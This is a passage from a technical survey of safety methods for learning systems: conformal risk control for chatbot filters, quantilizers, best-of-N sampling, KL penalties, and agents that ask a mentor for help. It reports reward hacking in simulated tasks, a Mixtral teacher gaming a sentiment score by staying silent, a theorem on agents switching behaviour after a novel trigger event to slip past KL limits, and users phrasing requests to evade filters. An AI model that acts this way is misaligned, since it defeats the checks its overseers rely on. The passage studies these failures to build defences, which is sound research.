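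Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train neural networks on stored data, kept the pessimism about unfamiliar actions but mostly gave up on stating a failure probability. A well-known example is conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a network to predict the value of each action and adds a penalty that lowers its predictions for actions that are rare in the data. The theory gives a lower bound on a policy's value if the penalty is large enough, but in practice users tune the size of the penalty as they would any other setting.

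A penalty doesn't require counting trials, so it can be used when no two situations are exactly alike and counting is impossible. It also lets the learner improve on the baseline with far less data than a strict test requires. Emerson and Guy applied offline reinforcement learning to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. This approach raised the share of time spent in the healthy blood sugar range from 61.6% to 65.3% compared with the strongest existing method, with no associated increase in low blood sugar. It used less than a tenth of the data that a learner experimenting directly would have needed.

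That is good evidence that the method works on average. But it doesn't give a doctor the probability that the new settings are safe for a particular patient. The Seldonian algorithm does, at least approximately. Most users evidently preferred a better policy with no stated probability to a result of "no solution found".

### Setting a threshold with a held-out sample

The statistics are much easier when a system makes one decision at a time and the operator only needs to set a threshold. Suppose a company has a chatbot and a filter that scores each answer's apparent risk from 0 to 1. The company shows an answer only if its score is below a threshold. It wants to withhold as few answers as possible while letting harmful answers reach users in at most 10% of conversations.

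The company takes a held-out sample of 1,000 questions, which it did not use to build the filter, and has people judge the chatbot's answers. It then counts how many harmful answers each of five thresholds would have let through. There are two common ways to use this sample.

Learn then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes an upper confidence bound for every threshold. As Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, explain, it divides δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05 and five candidates, Hoeffding's inequality adds

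$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(5/0.05)}{2\times 1000}} = 0.048$$

to each observed rate. Conformal risk control, a 2022 method by some of the same researchers, instead adds one imaginary harmful answer to the sample. It requires that $(h+1)/(n+1)$ is at most 0.10, where $h$ is the number of harmful answers shown and $n$ the number of questions.

| Threshold | Harmful answers shown | Learn then Test bound | Conformal risk control |
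|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 130 | 17.8% | 13.1% |
| 0.7 | 94 | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 61 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.3 | 38 | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 6.0% | 1.3% |

Learn then Test allows a threshold of 0.3, while conformal risk control allows 0.7 because its guarantee is weaker. With Learn then Test, there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate at the chosen threshold is at most 10%. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the rate is at most 10% on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so the rate at the particular threshold the company gets may be somewhat above 10%. Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter threshold never lets more harm through, which is true of this filter.

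Neither method requires knowledge of how the chatbot works, so both are far easier to apply to a large model than SafeOpt or a shield, which need a rate limit or a map of the dangers.

### Applications to language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used these methods to choose the instructions that a developer places in front of a user's question. In one example, an organization has five instructions and five sample dialogues, which makes 25 combinations. It wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method returns any combinations that pass, and the organization picks the most helpful one. The method can also limit the average loss among the worst-off users, which an overall average can hide. Zollo and colleagues tested it on chat, medical summaries and computer code, with models of up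 to 40 billion parameters.

In most such tests, a second model assigns the toxicity scores, so the guarantee applies to those scores, not to what people would find toxic. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses this by calibrating the scores against human judgments. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a capable model should hand a question to a more cautious model or a person.

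*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian test to language models. It trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then checks the finished model on held-out data with a confidence bound. Safe RLHF lacked this formal test, but the test still relies on a cost model's scores.

### When the future does not resemble the sample

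All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the recorded ones. For importance weighting, this means the environment must keep responding to actions in the same way. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't, and noted that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because conditions change. A test that needs several days of data may therefore certify a policy for conditions that no longer hold.

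The questions users ask the chatbot may change. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.3, where 3.8% of the answers in its sample were harmful and shown. Some users then discover a way of phrasing requests that gets a harmful answer past the filter half the time. If such requests grow to 20% of all conversations, the overall rate is 0.8 × 3.8% + 0.2 × 50%, or 13%. This exceeds the company's limit even though its calculation was correct. Choosing a smaller δ would not have helped, because δ covers only bad luck in drawing the sample.

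Zollo and colleagues extended some of their bounds to cases where the deployment data differ from the sample. This correction needs information about the new population, which a developer can often get when a product moves to another country, but which is much harder to get for an attack that nobody has invented yet. Regularly recalibrating on recent questions handles slow drift, but attackers can respond to each new threshold, and recalibration comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

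## Quantilizers, best-of-N sampling and KL penalties

Users who look for phrasings that get past a filter exploit the gap between a score and what people want it to measure. A system that maximizes a score can exploit the same gap without an attacker. Suppose a program's only goal is to make money on the stock market. Its proxy reward, profit, doesn't account for market crashes, so if the most profitable plan involves causing a crash, a perfect maximizer will cause one. This is called reward hacking, and a system that searches better is more likely to find such a plan.

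Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed limiting the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the stock market example. The program picks at random from the best few percent of plans that a trusted source, such as a human trader, might come up with, instead of picking the single best plan. Taylor called such a system a quantilizer.

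### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives every action $a$ a probability $p(a)$, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q=1$, it samples from the base distribution itself. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

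The probabilities of the surviving actions add up to $q$, so dividing each by $q$ makes them add up to 1. The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ for any action is therefore at most $p(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base. This bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is or which actions are harmful. Suppose that one time in a million, human traders would choose a plan that crashes the market, and that this plan is the most profitable. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ chooses it one time in 10,000.

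No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward than a quantilizer. A guarantee that holds for every possible harm must hold for a harm that only one action causes, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward within that limit by raising the highest-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest.

Very small values of $q$ may not be worth the risk. If each action's score is its percentile among the base's actions, the base averages 50, the top tenth averages 95 and the top hundredth 99.5. Going from $q=0.1$ to $q=0.01$ gains 4.5 points and multiplies the permitted harm by ten. (A few percentile points can hide a large difference in profit, so this isn't always a bad trade.)

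### Where the bound stops helping

The base distribution has to be safe. If it is drawn from traders who crash the market one time in 200, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may crash it half the time.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose every ordinary action eventually does either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, equally often, through effects that no human can foresee. The good and harm cancel out on average, but the theorem's bound depends only on the harm, which averages 50 units per action. With $q=0.01$, the bound is 5,000 units, so a quantilizer could do 100 units of harm every time without exceeding it.

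The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that depends on many agents acting alike. Suppose a million people trade a stock, each sells on a given day with probability 0.001, and the market crashes if 50,000 sell at once. About 1,000 people sell, so a crash is practically impossible. If quantilizers with $q=0.01$ replace the traders, each can be up to 100 times as likely to sell and still satisfy its guarantee. At that limit, each sells with probability 0.1, about 100,000 sell, and a crash is almost certain.

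The same thing happens when one program makes many choices in a row. If it makes ten, each from the top tenth of the base, any particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. A disaster that requires one exact sequence, which people would produce by accident one time in ten billion, could become certain. The program could instead rank complete ten-step plans and draw from the top tenth. This keeps the factor at 10, but the program loses most of its freedom to pick a good action at each step.

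Even ordinary actions can add up to a dangerous result. A trading program could buy or sell one share every minute, where a person would do each half the time. Another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the result as software. No choice can be more than twice as likely as it would be for the person, yet together the choices can spell out any million-bit program, including a dangerous one.

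### Kosoy's version for many steps

If the harms of separate steps simply add up, the problem doesn't arise, because each step's expected harm rises at most tenfold and so the total does too. Kosoy, who also developed delegative reinforcement learning, used this observation to extend quantilization to environments where actions change the situation.

Kosoy assumes that harm comes from being in certain states, and that nobody knows which. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later times counting less, and let σ be the base policy. The "quantilal" policy maximizes

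$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward and $\eta$ reflects how much harm the base policy might be doing. If the base spends 0.1% of its time in some state and the new policy 2%, the ratio is 20, and with $\eta=0.01$ the policy loses 0.2 points. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the environment, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

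The result requires a known environment with a finite number of states, and those states must include whatever causes the harm. In the share-trading example, the policy would avoid spelling out the dangerous program only if the state description included the other computer's file. A designer who did not know about that computer would leave the file out. Kosoy planned to extend the method to environments the learner does not know in advance, where a base policy that seldom falls into traps could help the learner avoid them.

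### Three games with the wrong score

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing beats both imitation and maximizing. Carey splits an action's true value into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ over the human demonstrators' actions, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$.

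Suppose the demonstrators average 5 points on the proxy and lose 0.2 to the hidden part, for a true value of 4.8. If the top tenth averages 8 on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ is guaranteed a true value of at least $8 - 0.2/0.1 = 6$. If the top hundredth averages 9, the guarantee for $q=0.01$ is a useless $9 - 0.2/0.01 = -11$.

The result changes if the proxy can also miss something good. For example, drivers who check their mirrors may score worse on speed, and a quantilizer would then filter out demonstrations of this useful habit. Carey proved that when the part the proxy misses has no upper or lower limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

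Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded the car for being far to the right rather than for finishing. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey subtracted points for that trick when measuring true performance. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations.

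The maximizers gamed all three tasks. One parked the car on the right-hand hill, and another leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on every task. In Hopper, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Carey points out that the networks only approximated the top demonstrations. A shortage of data may also have hurt the results, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is just 38 games.

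### Best-of-N sampling has the same bound

Developers of language models often use a simpler procedure called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most widely used methods of its kind and note that developers also use it throughout the later stages of training frontier models.

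Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N samples, so the chance of returning it is at most N times its probability under the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this bound in its proofs. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, best-of-100 returns it with at most a one-in-10,000 chance, no matter how wrong the reward model is. For the same bound, the quantilizer's answers rank slightly higher on average, at percentile 99.5 compared with 99.0 for best-of-100.

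To calculate a risk from the bound, a developer has to know how often the base model produces a disaster. A developer who samples 30,000 answers and finds no disasters still can't rule out a rate of nearly one in 10,000, which best-of-100 could raise to about 1%. The bound also compounds over steps, as it does for quantilizers. An agent that uses best-of-100 for each of ten successive actions can make a particular sequence up to $10^{20}$ times as likely.

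### Why a KL limit is weaker

Developers who train a language model with human feedback usually keep it near its starting point with a KL penalty. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. Best-of-N also has a KL divergence from its base, of at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 100 this is 4.6 − 1.0, or about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Other policies within 3.6 nats of the base can be much less safe than best-of-100. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million event can become under a KL limit, and under best-of-N with the same divergence.

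| KL limit (nats) | Most the limit allows | Most that best-of-N allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.5% | 0.0006% (N = 6) |
| 3.6 | 30% | 0.01% (N = 100) |
| 10.0 | 76% | 6% (N = 60,000) |

With a KL limit of 13.8 nats, an event that had a one-in-a-million chance can become certain. The limit allows such large increases because KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of probability ratios. Raising the event's probability from one in a million to 30% multiplies it by 300,000, but the logarithm of 300,000 is only 12.6, and it gets 30% of the weight in the average. Best-of-N and quantilizers limit how much the probability of each individual output can increase.

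A model that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty doesn't necessarily reach these worst cases. The ideal solution multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely, but the one-in-a-million answer could still reach a probability of about 2%.

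If the rewards are percentiles, the danger mostly disappears. The ideal solution with a divergence of 3.6 nats then makes no output more than about 100 times as likely as before, as with best-of-100. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) similarly found that drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, instead of fixing it, gives almost the same result as the ideal solution when rewards are evenly spread. So the KL penalty is risky mainly when a few strange outputs can score far above everything else, and a flawed reward model may well give such scores.

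A KL limit does guarantee that any output impossible under the base stays impossible, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. Some other measures of distance don't guarantee even this. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, a maximizer can put nearly 10% of its probability on the highest-scoring action, even if the base would never take it.

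### Limits relative to a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned that developers never have the trusted policy itself, only a model that learned to predict it. Such a model can't rule out everything the trusted people would never do. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

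Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows how much room this leaves. Their imitator, ξ, is an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and that now occurs, and let $U$ be the score that the agent maximizes. For any value $v$ below the best achievable one, some policy $\pi$ does better than $v$ while

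$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(x_{<2t})\bigr)}{\log 2}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $d$ is a small constant and $x_{<2t}$ is the history so far. The third $K$ is for a number that the policy needs for its calculations. Neither the amount of training data nor the length of the agent's life appears in the bound.

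The proof adds a switch to any program that explains how the trusted people behave. The modified program behaves identically until $E$ happens, then does whatever maximizes $U$. Data from before $E$ can't distinguish the two programs, and the modified one is only slightly longer, so the imitator still gives it some weight. If the switch adds 20 bits, that weight is about a millionth of the original program's. A policy that follows the modified program with certainty therefore has a KL divergence of only about 14 nats from the imitator.

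For example, $E$ might be the first time the clock shows the year 2030. Records from earlier years can't establish that people will then carry on as before, so the imitator has to assign some probability to a sudden change, and an agent seeking the reward can wait for that date. As data accumulates, some of these events pass without any change in behavior, which rules them out. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

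The idealized predictor cannot be built, and a useful switch would probably take many more than 20 bits. With a total budget of 10 or 20 nats, the theorem may not apply to any real system. The theorem matters more for agents that run for a long time with a budget set per token (a word or piece of a word). At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has a total budget of 1,000 nats, enough for a switch of about 1,400 bits.

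### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies as cheerful as possible, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. They could not get the usual KL penalty to work, because the teacher either learned as if there were no penalty or learned nothing. Instead, they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

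With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

The first few replies used most of the divergence budget. After several silences in a row, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

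They also estimated how humanlike the behavior was. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model of real people but was more than 10 nats away from the people themselves. GPT-3.5, as the judge, chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

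The experiment supports the claim that an agent can incur only a small KL penalty while pushing an imitator into simple behavior that people would not show. It doesn't test whether the best way to get a high reward is usually simple, which the theorem also requires, and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, is far less serious than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when unsure.

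### More samples, worse answers

Best-of-N caps how much likelier a bad answer can get, but the cap rises with N, and so does the damage from a flawed reward model. Huang and colleagues give the first full analysis of this. Suppose true and proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy's typical error on the base model's answers is ε. Compared with a better model, best-of-N falls short by at most about

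$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $C$ measures how rarely the base model gives the kind of answers that the better model gives. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, at which point the bound says nothing.

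Huang and colleagues proved that this deterioration happens in some problems, and that even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. With ε = 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and $C$.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-N and several similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction as the search gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Usually it rises to a peak and then falls. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak, but it needs a set of answers with known true rewards.

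### Methods that tolerate large N

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the search. It works as follows:

1. It draws N answers and scores them with the reward model.
2. It gives each answer the weight $(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$, or zero if that is negative. Here $\hat r$ is the score, β is a setting that the user chooses, and the algorithm picks the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
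3. It goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The first one it accepts is the output.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.55. The method never chooses answers that score below it, and the top answer becomes about 4.5 times as likely as under the base model. More samples don't change these figures. Above the cutoff, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially, as it would with a KL penalty, so one extremely overrated answer gains much less. Huang and colleagues proved that with a well-chosen β the method's error is of the best possible order, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

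They tested it on several benchmarks with reward models of different quality. The table shows the change in accuracy on elementary school math problems, relative to Phi-3-Mini, a small model, without selection. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
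| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the worst reward model, the method prevented the loss but gained almost nothing. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did just as well. Many of the differences across the benchmarks were not statistically significant, and the table uses the best value of β, which a developer would have to find first. The method seems useful mainly for protecting against a bad reward model.

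Sriraman and Block judged best-of-N more favorably because they used a different standard. They measured how often an answer beats one from the base model, since people usually train reward models on such comparisons. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its performance still declines when N is too large, so they looked for a version that avoids this decline.

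Sriraman and Block's solution is to draw many answers and return a random one from the top fraction $1/M$. With 10,000 answers and M = 100, it picks at random among the best 100. As the number of answers grows, this becomes a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. They proved that it has the same optimal performance as well-tuned best-of-N and that drawing more answers never weakens its guarantee. They still expect best-of-N to remain dominant, because their method also has a parameter to tune and otherwise performs about the same.

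Win rates are a poor standard for safety because they count an answer that is slightly worse than its rival and one that causes a disaster equally, as a single loss. A method can be optimal by this measure and still produce the occasional catastrophe, which Taylor's bound was supposed to limit.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a more practical method, which combines a language model with one or more reward models and learns a weight for each from a small sample of questions with known answers. A reward model that tends to prefer wrong answers can get a negative weight. In tests on math problems and questions about images, this made the system more robust to bad reward models without hurting its performance.

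Adding reward models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a single model is right 84% of the time. Four models with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four are right only 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 92%. Like HedgeTune, the method depends on a small calibration sample, which will rarely contain the one-in-a-million answer.

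### Independent inventions of the same idea

Judging by the citations, language model developers did not take these methods from Taylor. The earliest forerunner of ChatGPT's KL penalty that Cohen and colleagues list is a 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who fine-tuned programs that generate melodies and molecules. When Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human preferences in 2019, they credited Jaques's work for their KL constraint, which they used to stop the model from drifting too far from natural text. Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization separately, as a "closely related approach".

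Sriraman and Block trace best-of-N to a 2020 paper by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues on summarizing text. Picking the best of several drafts is obvious enough that people could have thought of it independently. An early online discussion of quantilizers included nearly the same method, drawing a batch of samples and ranking them, for cases where $q$ is not very small. One participant objected that this would be too slow for a system that really had to search. The discussion could have influenced later work on best-of-N without being cited.

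There is better evidence that people kept reinventing the quantilizer. Carey reports that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch arrived at it independently in 2017, as a way to stop a planning program from exploiting errors in its model of the world. Sriraman and Block derived it again in 2026 from a different starting point. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues cite Taylor.

Developers therefore use Taylor's mechanism, but mostly without the safety calculation that motivated it. Recent theoretical work treats N as a way to get better answers, measured by average reward or win rate. To use the bound for safety, developers would first have to estimate how often the base model does something disastrous and decide how much of an increase is acceptable.

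## Learners that ask for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues proposed asking for help as a remedy for the weakness of KL limits, but it also solves the problem of the two unmarked buttons. If the learner can watch someone who knows the machine press the right button, it needs to ask only once and never has to risk pressing the wrong one.

Researchers call the person a learner asks for help a mentor, an advisor or a demonstrator, and a trusted program can play the same role. With a mentor, a learner can avoid traps in a world it knows almost nothing about, because it can find out what is safe without trying everything itself. The hard part is deciding when to ask. Asking every time is safe but saves no work, and a learner that stops asking too early may walk into a trap it doesn't know about.

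### Knowing what it knows

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows", an early formal framework for learners that can admit uncertainty. In each round, the learner must either make an accurate prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

In one example, one regular customer at a bar starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out whenever the first is there without the second. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner is told who is in the bar each night and makes a prediction only if all the remaining pairs imply the same outcome. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and sees what happens, which rules out at least one pair, so it can say this at most 89 times. A learner that went with the majority of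 the remaining pairs, and saw the outcome every night, would make at most six mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong may therefore have to say "I don't know" many more times than a learner that always guesses would make mistakes.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to help learners explore efficiently by showing them where they still had something to learn. A learner that has to avoid traps can use the same information to hand over control instead of exploring.

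### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy turned this into a reinforcement learning method with a bound on regret. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least some small probability of taking the best action. The algorithm works as follows:

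1. It starts with equal belief in every hypothesis.
2. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and watches.
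4. It updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

The check in step 3 keeps the learner out of traps as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, because every action the advisor might take is safe.

Kosoy's bound depends on how far ahead the learner plans. If this horizon is $H$ rounds, total regret grows at most in proportion to $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations roughly in proportion to $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of at most 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and about 10 delegations. With 100 million rounds, the regret is at most a million, or 0.01 per round, and the learner delegates about 100 times.

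This regret is relative to the best possible policy, so the learner can end up performing much better than its advisor. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets the requirements. But the constants in the regret bound are large, and going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000. The theorem also requires a finite number of situations, a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and settings chosen in advance for the intended horizon.

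### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses about the world, such as every world a computer program could simulate. What happens next can depend on the entire past, so the agent may never see the same situation twice.

Their agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across these models. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this estimate beats the agent's own worst case by a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero whatever it does.

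Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world model, and $c_E$ is smaller for events that are harder to describe. If nobody has caused $E$ yet and the mentor never would, it will probably never happen.

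The designers do not have to describe or even anticipate $E$. The proof uses the trick that undermined KL limits, but here it supports safety. For every world model, the agent also considers a copy in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened, and past data cannot rule this copy out. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy in its set, so any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero.

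The required level of pessimism, β, can be very high. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. The theorem also applies equally to welcome and unwelcome events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of accident would avoid many useful innovations too. Nor does the theorem ensure that the agent imitates its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

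### Three hypotheses and a threshold

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same kind of pessimism to a learner that has no reward and only tries to act as its mentor would. Suppose it is learning to run a boiler from a human operator. It has three hypotheses about what the operator would do at this moment:

| Hypothesis | Current probability | Raise the heat | Wait | Shut down |
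|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.25 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 0.05 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. With α = 0.1, it keeps B, which meets its threshold of 0.095, and drops C, which falls short of its threshold of 0.1. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to that action. It raises the heat with probability 50%, waits with probability 20%, and never shuts the boiler down by itself. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks the operator to act.

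With α = 0.04, C also stays, and the imitator asks for help 90% of the time. With α = 0.3, only A stays, and the imitator never asks.

The imitator updates its beliefs only when it asks. If it asks now and the operator shuts the boiler down, that rules out A and raises the probability of C from 5% to 64%. An imitator that had already stopped asking would have kept raising the heat.

### What the imitator's bounds say

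The true hypothesis always stays in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial probability. If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, this bound is 70% for α = 0.1 and 97% for α = 0.01.

As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator by itself is never more likely to take an action than the operator would be. An action the operator would never take therefore stays impossible. Rare events can still become more likely, because the operator's answers add to the imitator's own choices. If A is true, the operator would wait 20% of the time. The imitator waits by itself in 20% of rounds, and in another 6% it asks and the operator waits, for a total of 26%. Over ten such rounds, ten waits in a row would be almost 14 times as likely.

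This effect fades as questions become rarer, so the safety proof depends on the bound on questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round $t$ and there are $K$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{K}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The probability of asking must shrink over time, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For the boiler with α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 252 million, so the formula would allow the imitator to ask in each of the first 252 million rounds.

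The bound on rare events also depends on this number. For the same boiler, even after one round, the bound is informative only about events the operator would cause with probability below about $10^{-274}$.

Cohen and colleagues found that the imitator asked for help far less often than the formula allows when they simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and an α of $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs, each with roughly 12,000 requests for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times, compared with the roughly $2\times10^{50}$ allowed, and no client left. The theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but only the simulation suggests that this could happen soon enough to be useful.

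### Why nobody can run these agents

If the hypotheses include every computable world, no computer can calculate their probabilities exactly. Limiting them to programs that run within a set time makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are about $10^{30}$ programs of just 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. The pessimistic agent also has to compare all possible policies in every world model it keeps.

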